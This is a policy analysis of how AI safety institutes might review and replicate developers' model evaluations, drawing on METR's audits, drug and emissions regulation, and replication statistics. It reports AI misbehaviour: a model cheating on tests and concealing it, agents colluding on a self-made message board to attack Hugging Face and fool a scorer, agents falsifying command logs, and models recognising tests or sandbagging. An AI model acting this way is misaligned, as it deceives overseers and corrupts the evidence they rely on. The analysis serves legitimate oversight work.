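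METR also drew some reassurance from Sol's open misbehavior. OpenAI had detected and reported incidents in which the model cheated or concealed what it had done, so METR thought the company would probably catch worse tendencies. This inference is only partly convincing, because the incidents show that OpenAI catches some misbehavior but not how much it misses. METR recognized that a future model with fewer visible problems might have learned to evade detection, and said that ruling this out would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

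STREAM asks testers to state what result would have changed their conclusion. That statement is the best document for this check, provided they wrote it before the test. It is a bad sign if they would have reached the same conclusion from almost any result.

### Three reviews of other people's evidence

METR has also reviewed evidence when it was not the primary tester. Its reviews show how much an auditor can learn this way and how much still depends on the developer.

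Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). METR (2025) reviewed their method. OpenAI shared an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, a different model on which it had first tried the method. METR and other reviewers then met the researchers.

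OpenAI let reviewers suggest better elicitation or additional tests only if it could carry out the suggestion within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of biology protocols. OpenAI's earlier o3 model had beaten the expert baseline in the other three biology tests, so the ProtocolQA result could determine whether a model counted as high-risk. OpenAI fixed an earlier version of the test that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. It also added biology protocols with deliberate errors to the training data.

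OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR counted eight, including five of the six urgent ones. It judged that OpenAI had only partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as high-risk. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not show them to METR. METR could therefore help improve the experiments but couldn't check whether the results had crossed those thresholds.

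In the summer of 2025, Anthropic assessed whether its Claude Opus 4 model might deliberately undermine the company's work or safety research in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not zero. METR officially reviewed the report from 20 August to 28 October. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from its tests of the model's behavior, and answers to METR's assurance checklist.

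A follow-up question led to the most useful discovery. Anthropic had first said that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. This mattered because Anthropic's argument relied partly on the model being unable to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. The company revised parts of its report. Over the whole process, the significant issues in METR's review fell from six to three, and the minor ones from 17 to nine.

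METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic had overstated some of its evidence. For example, Anthropic cited its exercises in which auditors found a model's hidden goal, but METR replied that the planted behavior was so broad and easy to trigger that finding it was weak evidence that Anthropic would catch something subtle.

METR could not verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also wanted to compare the checklist answers with accounts from employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. A company determined to mislead METR could probably still have done so.

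METR has since reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. For that review, METR (2026) read five passages omitted from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. When a document is still changing, an auditor also has to say which version it read. METR (2026) reviewed two drafts of the report and promised to update its review if the published text differed in ways that affected its opinions.

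OpenAI gave outsiders much more data after the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company over three visits in July and August 2026. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI also provided free use of its models for the analysis, a contribution METR valued at roughly $400,000.

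They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through a message board they had made themselves. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

The extra visits improved the investigation considerably. At first the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that its data was incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. To estimate what was still missing, the team took 100 random messages and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. The team concluded that it had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Any auditor can use this method when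 a developer holds two separate records of the same events.

METR also could not question the main model involved or try to reproduce its behavior, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. It agreed with METR on seven questions, six of which closely matched ones METR had described in an earlier post. They also agreed to leave out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require running every model involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behavior.

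The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team relied on AI agents to analyze them. These agents made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data behind a draft chart. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that Sol lied about its findings, but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

OpenAI later announced that it would isolate its test environments better, restrict internet access and spend more on monitoring models' reasoning, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. OpenAI had also hired the security firm CrowdStrike and run its own investigation, so it is hard to tell which changes, if any, came from METR's work.

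In all three cases, the developer had some control over what METR could publish. OpenAI made METR remove from its gpt-oss review a comparison with a confidential draft, while Anthropic asked for no changes. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. An institute with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to worry about whether companies would invite it again.

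### What drug regulators have that AI auditors lack

To evaluate new drugs, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long relied on clinical trials that drug companies organize and pay for. The FDA's reviewers reanalyze the data, and its inspectors visit a sample of the hospitals and clinics that took part. This is close to a method audit, so the FDA's experience suggests that a state can judge dangerous products this way. But the agency has several supports that AI auditors mostly lack.

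**Registered protocols.** A company must give the FDA its trial plan before it tests a new drug on people in the United States, and most later-stage trials must also appear in a public register. If the company changes its main measure of success after seeing the results, reviewers can notice the change. AI developers have no general duty to file their test plans in advance. OpenAI may well have fixed its biology thresholds beforehand, as it told METR, but outsiders can't check whether they changed without seeing them. METR suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation that uses them. An institute could support this at little expense by keeping a dated, confidential copy of every test plan.

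FDA reviewers receive individual patients' records in a standard format, as well as the company's averages, so they can check how the result changes if they handle dropouts differently in the analysis, much as METR did with Sol's cheating runs. AI transcripts can be even more detailed than patient records, because they can show each step the model took. The problem is getting access to them. METR saw the Hugging Face transcripts because OpenAI invited it, whereas the European Commission can demand a developer's documents. No regulator yet requires a standard format for transcripts, so an auditor may have to write new software for each developer.

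**Penalties for fraud.** The FDA can reject unreliable data and bar dishonest researchers from running trials, and prosecutors can charge people who falsify results. In AI, METR cannot punish anyone, but the EU can fine a company for giving the European Commission misleading information. California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends billions on its models.

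Site inspections are the hardest part of the FDA's system to copy. An inspector can compare the company's data with a hospital's medical records, which the company does not normally control, but a developer that tests a model on its own servers often holds the only record. An institute could require the developer to file a digital fingerprint of each transcript as soon as a run ends, which would expose any later editing.

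That would not stop the model from tampering with the record during the run. In roughly 7 percent of the Hugging Face transcripts, METR found that an agent had run one command and made it look as if it had run another. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they mean an AI auditor has to consider whether the model, as well as the company, has falsified the evidence.

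## Choosing results to replicate and judging disagreements

An auditor who reads transcripts depends on a record that the developer kept and the model may have altered. The institute gets its own record by rerunning a test. But it can repeat only some of the results it receives, so it has to choose them well. It also needs a way to judge what went wrong when its result differs from the reported one.

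### Random, risk-weighted and triggered selection

Suppose an institute receives 40 results in a year, four of them are wrong, and it replicates eight at random. The chance that it misses all four is (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 39 percent, so it has about a 61 percent chance of picking at least one wrong result. If only one of the 40 is wrong, the chance of picking it is 8 in 40, or 20 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of four wrong results, the institute would have to replicate 21 of the 40.

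Eight successful replications are also weak evidence that the other 32 results are correct. If 11 of the 40 were wrong, eight random picks would still miss all 11 about 6 percent of the time. The institute therefore couldn't rule out, at the usual 5 percent level, that more than a quarter of the results were wrong. All of these figures rest on the optimistic assumption that a replication always exposes a wrong result.

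Random selection means every tester has to expect a check, and it is the only method that gives a fair estimate of how often reports are wrong. Its drawback is that a routine benchmark is as likely to be checked as a test of weapons knowledge.

Under risk-weighted selection, the institute replicates more of the results that would do the most harm if they were wrong, or that seem most likely to be wrong. Suppose 10 of the 40 results are high-risk and 30 are routine, and the institute replicates six high-risk results and two routine ones. If three of the four wrong results are high-risk, its chance of selecting at least one wrong result rises to 97 percent. If all four are routine, the chance falls to 25 percent.

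The benefit therefore depends on how well the institute can guess where the errors are. Evidence from environmental inspections in India suggests that even a poorly informed regulator can guess well enough to help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that doubled the inspection rate for a group of industrial plants, with the extra inspections assigned at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and could visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about the plants. The factor of three is less certain than the experimental result because the simulations rest on a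 model of how the regulator and the plants behave.

In triggered selection, the institute replicates a result only when it has a reason to doubt it. An employee might complain, a score might fall far below the trend, or two firms might report different results for the same model. This focuses replication on suspect results, but the institute will miss errors that look normal, and a tester who knows the triggers can avoid setting them off.

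An institute with eight replications a year could use four on high-risk results and two on random ones, and keep two in reserve for replications that some event triggers. It should publish the odds of a check but not which results it will repeat, since a tester who knew that would need to be careful only with those results.

### What it takes to deter misreporting

Replication can also improve the results that the institute never repeats, if testers fear being caught. A tester who weighs the odds will report honestly if

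chance of replication × chance that replication exposes the misreporting × penalty > gain from misreporting

If a result has a 20 percent chance of replication and replication always detects misreporting, the penalty for misreporting must be more than five times the gain from it. If replication detects misreporting only half the time, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain. Risk-weighting changes the chance of replication for each kind of result. In the example above, a high-risk result has a 60 percent chance of replication, so a penalty of 1.7 times the gain is enough. A routine result has a 1 in 15 chance, so the penalty must be more than 15 times the gain.

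If a developer could gain $20 million by hiding a bad result and releasing a model on time, a 20 percent chance of replication would deter it only if the penalty exceeded $100 million, five times the gain. At the same chance of replication, California's maximum fine of $1 million for a false statement would deter a developer only if it stood to gain less than $200,000. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $900 million for a company with a turnover of $30 billion. That would deter the company from hiding a result for a gain of up to $180 million, if it expected to pay the maximum. For a private evaluator, the worst penalty is probably losing its license, and with it all future income from testing.

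The formula applies only to deliberate misreporting. Fining testers for every failed replication would also punish those who had bad luck or weaker tools, and could discourage them from volunteering their doubts. An institute therefore has to establish why a replication failed before it penalizes anyone.

### The Gujarat experiment

A two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when a regulator checks auditors' work and changes who pays them. Since 1996, Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to file a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator.

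Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

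Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, which they picked at random. The changes had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
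- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000, and the rest 40,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors at these plants had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, while the back-checks found 59 percent over it. In the auditors' reports, 73 percent of particle readings fell just under the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent in the back-checks. An AI institute that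 received enough reports could look for the same pattern, since a cluster of scores just below a danger threshold would be a good reason to replicate some of them.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants covered by the new one, which suggests that the incentives made the difference, rather than better selection of auditors. Some false reporting continued, however. Auditors still reported 39 percent of particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

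Pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system about six months after the last audits, mainly because the dirtiest plants released less water pollution. A few extreme readings account for part of this difference, and capping them reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

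Duflo and colleagues think the dirtiest plants improved most because they were the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70 percent of the time when it found a reading more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. A safety institute with no power to act on a bad result might therefore get more honest reports without getting safer models.

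The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much the back-checks achieved alone. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but it was introduced for all treated plants at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the back-checks.

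The experiment is therefore better evidence for replicating the work of independently assigned evaluators than for replicating developers' own tests. A developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result, and no system for assigning evaluators can remove that interest. Pollution was also easier to check than AI is, because the auditors and the colleges could follow the same standard procedure and take thousands of readings.

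### When two scores differ

Even two honest and competent testers will rarely get exactly the same score. Suppose a developer reports that a model completed a cyberattack in 12 of 100 runs, and the institute gets 21 successes in 100. Together they have 33 successes in 200 runs, or 16.5 percent. If the true success rate were the same in both tests, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.165 × 0.835 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.052

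The gap of 0.09 is about 1.7 times its standard error, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5 percent level.

That doesn't mean the two results agree. The 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 19 percentage points, so the institute's true rate could be the same as the developer's or far higher. With 100 runs each, the two testers had only about a 40 percent chance of detecting a true gap of nine points. They would need about 260 runs each for an 80 percent chance.

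The testers would need more runs if the tasks were related. Suppose the tasks come in groups of ten, each built around the same software flaw. A model that finds the flaw in one task will often find it in the other nine, so the tenth task adds much less information than an unrelated one would. If results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the standard correction multiplies the number of runs by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3, or 3.7, and each tester needs about 960 runs. The institute can avoid much of this increase by using the same tasks as the developer and comparing results task by task, since the difficulty is then the same for both, but the comparison will apply only to those tasks.

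A difference between the developer's and the institute's results can change a decision even if it is not statistically significant. Suppose the institute considers a model acceptable only if the top of the 95 percent interval is below 20 percent. The model passes on the developer's interval of about 6 to 18 percent but fails on the institute's interval of 13 to 29 percent. If both used the same method, they can combine their runs, which gives an interval of 11 to 22 percent, and the model still fails. The institute should run more tests and treat the model as over the threshold in the meantime. It should fix the number of extra runs in advance, because a tester who keeps going until the difference becomes significant will sometimes find one that doesn't exist.

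### Why a higher score tells more than a match

If further runs confirm the gap, the institute should usually give the higher score more weight. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A model that fails to complete an attack might have succeeded with better tools, more training or a different prompt, and testers have no known way to rule this out.

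One example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5 percent of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. Another project gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 percent when given one attempt and all of them when given several. A replication that used the first setup would have confirmed the 5 percent result.

If the model scores higher in the institute's test than in the developer's, and the successes are genuine, the developer underestimated the model. A lower score may only mean that the institute was worse at getting the model to perform, but the developer may also have counted cheating or faulty tasks as successes.

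The value of a matching score depends on how the institute got it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the developer missed an important ability in the model. If the institute repeats the developer's procedure exactly, it will miss the ability too, so a match leaves the chance at 20 percent. If the institute instead uses its own methods, and these would reveal a missed ability half the time, a match lowers the chance to about 11 percent (0.1 / 0.9).

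Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic, since they don't think failing to find an ability is strong evidence that a model lacks it. They accept that testers can have an edge over attackers when the concern is misuse. Even then, an institute might be better than amateurs at drawing out a model's abilities, but it would find it harder to outdo a hostile state.

### How much the harness can change a score

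On the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, two correct results for the same model can be far apart. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that earlier work isn't lost. The table gives the scores for each level of reasoning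 effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing only the effort setting moved the score by as much as 45 percentage points in the Standard harness, but by about three in the Provider Adapter. A developer could report 99.9 percent and an institute 17.5, both honestly, and a significance test would show only that the gap was unlikely to be due to chance, not what caused it.

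ARC Prize now publishes both figures because the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker built for it. For dangerous abilities, the second figure usually matters more, since an attacker would use whatever works best. But comparisons between models should use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 percent against 7.8 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. TNW had made the same mistake in its coverage.

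### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

An institute can save time by checking the cheapest explanations first:

1. Compare the documents to see whether both sides tested the same model version, with the same safeguards, tasks, budget and number of attempts.
2. Exchange transcripts and score each other's runs. If the gap disappears, the scoring caused it.
3. Calculate whether chance could explain the gap that remains.
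4. Run the model in both harnesses, then change one setting at a time.
5. Compare how the model behaved in the two tests, and look for signs that it recognized one of them as a test.
6. Investigate whether anyone left out runs or altered the records.

The first three steps need no new runs. Misreporting comes last because the institute can hardly prove it while an innocent explanation is still possible. The institute should still secure the developer's logs at the start, so that nobody can change them while it works through the list.

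Suppose the first three steps don't explain the difference between 12 and 21 successes in the example. The institute could then run the test 300 times in each harness. If the model succeeded 63 times in the institute's harness and 37 times in the developer's, z would be about 2.8, and the harness would be the likely cause. The institute would have reproduced both results, and nobody would have misreported anything. The institute should still use the higher figure to judge the danger, and the developer should correct its report.

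In July 2026, OpenAI traced a disagreement of this kind to the test harness, after GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly on ARC-AGI-3. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its staff read some of the model's attempts and saw that it spent a long time on each action but made little progress. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

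OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding a fault in the test rather than in its model. It also reports a score only for the two changes combined, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed. These are both good reasons for an outside body to repeat the comparison. ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support the main point, since a harness with similar features raised that model's score too.

### When a replication repeats the error

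All of this can fail if both sides use a test that gives the wrong answer. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the classic example. American regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, and Volkswagen's software detected when a car was taking the official test. According to the California Air Resources Board's release *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls on fully only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The case covered roughly 482,000 cars in the United States, from model years 2009 onward. If a second laboratory had repeated the official test exactly, the cars would have passed again.

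A different test exposed Volkswagen's excess emissions. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) of West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on set routes in California. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that they also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometers, mostly on highways. One Volkswagen exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

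The road test raised suspicion but did not establish the cause. Regulators had to investigate further and demand an explanation before Volkswagen admitted what it had done. The admission came on 3 September 2015 (CARB, 2015), almost 16 months after the university's report of May 2014.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then told carmakers that it would add tests designed to find such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). California began using new screening tests alongside the standard ones, including on Volkswagen's larger diesels. The list of affected cars in the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* now includes the Audi Q5 and Q7, which the first notice did not mention.

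An AI model might learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen had to write software to do this. Some recent models clearly act on the knowledge that they are being scored, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack and GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

These cases are only partial evidence that AI models pose the problem Volkswagen's cars did. Agents told to find a flag can easily tell that they are in an exercise, and both they and Sol used what they knew to raise their scores. For a reviewer of dangerous abilities, a model that recognizes a test and deliberately does badly is a greater concern. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that a misaligned model might do this, and METR concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably wasn't. But an institute can't assume that later models won't, and an exact replication would be a poor way to find out, because a model that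 recognized the first test would probably recognize the second.

An institute should use some of its replications to test the same ability in different ways. It could write new tasks, change the harness and make the work look like an ordinary customer's request. It could also compare the test results with records of how the model behaves in real use. An exact repeat would still be useful for checking whether the first tester ran the test properly and reported it honestly.

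Fine-tuning can help reveal abilities a model is hiding. Barnett and Thiergart think it might work for known kinds of software flaws, where people can supply examples to train on, but not for attacks that nobody has thought of. Another method is a honeypot, a situation in which the model seems able to do harm without anyone noticing. Harmful behavior in a honeypot reveals a problem, but its absence doesn't show that the model is safe, because the model may have recognized the test.

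Different tests also make disagreements harder to judge, because some of the gap between results may come from the change in conditions. A car might emit somewhat more on a hilly road than in a laboratory, but road conditions are unlikely to explain emissions of 35 times the limit. Before running a different test, the institute should write down how large a gap it expects from the new conditions alone. It should then investigate any larger gap.

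## What each arrangement costs in staff, money and time

An institute that reruns other people's tests, sometimes with new tasks or a different harness, still does a good deal of testing itself. Supporters of review assume it can cover many more models than an institute that runs every test. Whether it can depends on how long a careful review takes, how many tests it reruns, and what it has to maintain whether it reviews tests or runs them all.

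### How much testing there is to do

In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos, Fable and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Including those from Google, xAI and other developers, at least a dozen models a year will probably need testing.

Each model could be dangerous in several ways. UK AISI lists cyber misuse, autonomy, influence on people's views and the strength of safeguards among its research areas, and it also tests whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons. An institute that covered five risks with four tests each, and ran every test on one version with safeguards and one without, would need 40 test runs per release.

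The tests are also getting longer. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an AISI cyber test that involves a 32-step attack on a company network and would take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions research that simulates working with models capable of 200-hour tasks. To measure how well people do on just one task of that length, a tester would have to employ each participant for five working weeks. Ten participants would need 2,000 hours in total, more than a year's work for one person.

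Cheaper tests may make a model look safer than it is. AISI warned in July that cyber tests with small computing budgets can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as reported in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

### Who is available to do it

AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. In October the British government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

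The US center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a federal modernization fund brought the total to about $15 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that, even with the loan counted, AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The staffing ratio suggests the center has 30 or 40 people.

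The think tank IFP estimated that a "limited" version of the center, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year. A House bill would give the center $20 million, the most a House budget ceiling currently allows. The bill's sponsor, Representative Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million.

Private evaluators can now raise money on a similar scale. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, though donors may pay these over several years. It takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free computing on their models.

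Skilled people are harder to find than money. AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reports that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that people able to test models can easily earn more in the private sector. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says he thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because without one nobody can audit that role. By that standard, even an institute that only reviews tests would need a wide range of specialists.

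### How many people a state might need

Stein and colleagues used two methods to estimate that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of auditing staff, and they call the results "initial, rough approximations".

The first estimate divides the number of officials who do the auditing in each American case study by that industry's revenue, then scales the ratio to an AI industry with revenue of $25 billion. The table shows some of the results.

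| Regime | Officials who audit | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Radio-frequency devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that revenue is a poor guide to the amount of testing. An AI company that doubles its sales doesn't need twice as many tests. The nuclear figure is especially unreliable, because their notes list 36 officials and a market of about $0.36 billion, or 100 officials per billion dollars, but the scaled figure uses 67.

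The last row understates the staff that review requires. For company accounts, Stein and colleagues counted only the two officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission who handle the PCAOB's budget and board appointments. They left out the PCAOB's own inspectors, who do the work that a reviewing institute would do for AI.

The second estimate comes from 11 experts at AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits, who were asked how many people it would take to audit one model. They thought that if the risks were high, each of four demanding kinds of test would soon occupy 10 to 100 people for a month: expert red teaming, tests of autonomy and deception, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its effects on society. Judging the evidence from all the model tests would occupy 3 to 20 people for a month.

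For 12 models a year, that comes to 40 to 400 full-time staff to collect the evidence and 3 to 20 to judge it. The first range is too wide because it adds up the extremes, but on these figures judging the evidence takes about 5 to 8 percent as much work as collecting it.

That is encouraging for review, but the experts' estimates date from early 2024 and cover only the work of assessing evidence and making recommendations. Checking whether a tester left something out takes longer. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack still had gaps in its data after six days at OpenAI. Chiodo says a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need access to people.

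### A worked comparison

Suppose, for illustration, that an institute tests 12 releases a year, runs 40 tests on each, and needs 10 person-days per test. The tests would take 4,800 person-days a year, or about 22 people working 220 days each.

Now suppose that others run the tests, and the institute reviews all of them and replicates a fifth. If a review takes one day, the institute needs 480 days for review and 960 for replication, a total of 1,440. If a review takes three days, it needs 2,400. In general,

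institute's workload as a share of primary testing = (days to review a test ÷ days to run it) + share of tests replicated

This gives 30 percent (0.1 + 0.2) for one-day reviews and 50 percent (0.3 + 0.2) for three-day reviews. If a fifth of tests are replicated, review saves nothing once it takes eight days per test.

The formula assumes that a replication takes as long as the original test. It may take longer, because the institute has to trace any difference in scores to its cause. If replications took twice as long on average, the workload with three-day reviews would rise from 50 to 70 percent.

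The institute also has fixed costs. Even as a reviewer, it needs secure computers, working test environments and people to keep both up to date. If it chooses which results to replicate after seeing the reports, it must be ready to replicate almost any of them. Suppose this work takes ten people, or 2,200 person-days a year.

| Person-days a year | Institute runs all tests | One-day reviews | Three-day reviews |
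|---|---|---|---|
| Running or reviewing tests | 4,800 | 480 | 1,440 |
| Replication | 0 | 960 | 960 |
| Fixed work | 2,200 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Total | 7,000 | 3,640 | 4,600 |
| Share of primary testing | 100% | 52% | 66% |

The saving falls from 50–70 percent to 34–48 percent. It could be larger if the institute borrowed the testers' environments, since building a new one is expensive. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy. But any faults in a borrowed environment would affect the institute's tests too. The table also leaves out the staff who write requirements and license firms. An institute that only runs tests doesn't need those staff.

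On these assumptions, review scales better than primary testing as the number of models grows, because the fixed work stays roughly the same. The 7,000 person-days that cover 12 releases under primary testing would cover 24 with three-day reviews and 40 with one-day reviews, about two to three times as many.

How much an institute gains from reviewing tests instead of running them depends on its size. Running every test in this example would take 32 people, less than a third of AISI's technical staff, so AISI has enough people to do it. The same program would occupy most or all of the US center's staff. The center has more to gain from review, but would still need 17 to 21 people to do it.

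### The cost to everyone else

Review also shifts work to developers and private firms. Whether it adds to the total depends on which tests they would have run anyway.

Suppose a developer already runs all 40 tests on each of its models for its own purposes. The totals below exclude fixed work. If the institute runs the tests too, the two together spend 9,600 person-days a year. If the institute instead reviews the developer's results, at three days per test, the total falls to 7,200. If an accredited firm repeats the tests and the institute reviews the firm's work, the total rises to 12,000. Independent private testing with state review can therefore take more staff time overall than state testing, even though the institute's own staff spend less time on it.

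Taxpayers may still prefer testing by accredited firms, because fees can make the industry pay for it. But the firms compete with the institutes for the same experts. Firms can offer higher salaries, which may attract people who would never work for a government but may also draw away the government's own testers.

Some proposals would require even more staff. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter suggesting that developers give several evaluation groups the same access their own safety staff have. That would make it easier to spot a careless or lenient evaluator, but two groups each running the full set of tests would need twice the staff of one.

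### Time before release

A state institute can test a model while the developer is still running its own tests. If the institute reviews other parties' tests instead, it usually has to wait for the results, which can make the process longer even when reviewing takes less work.

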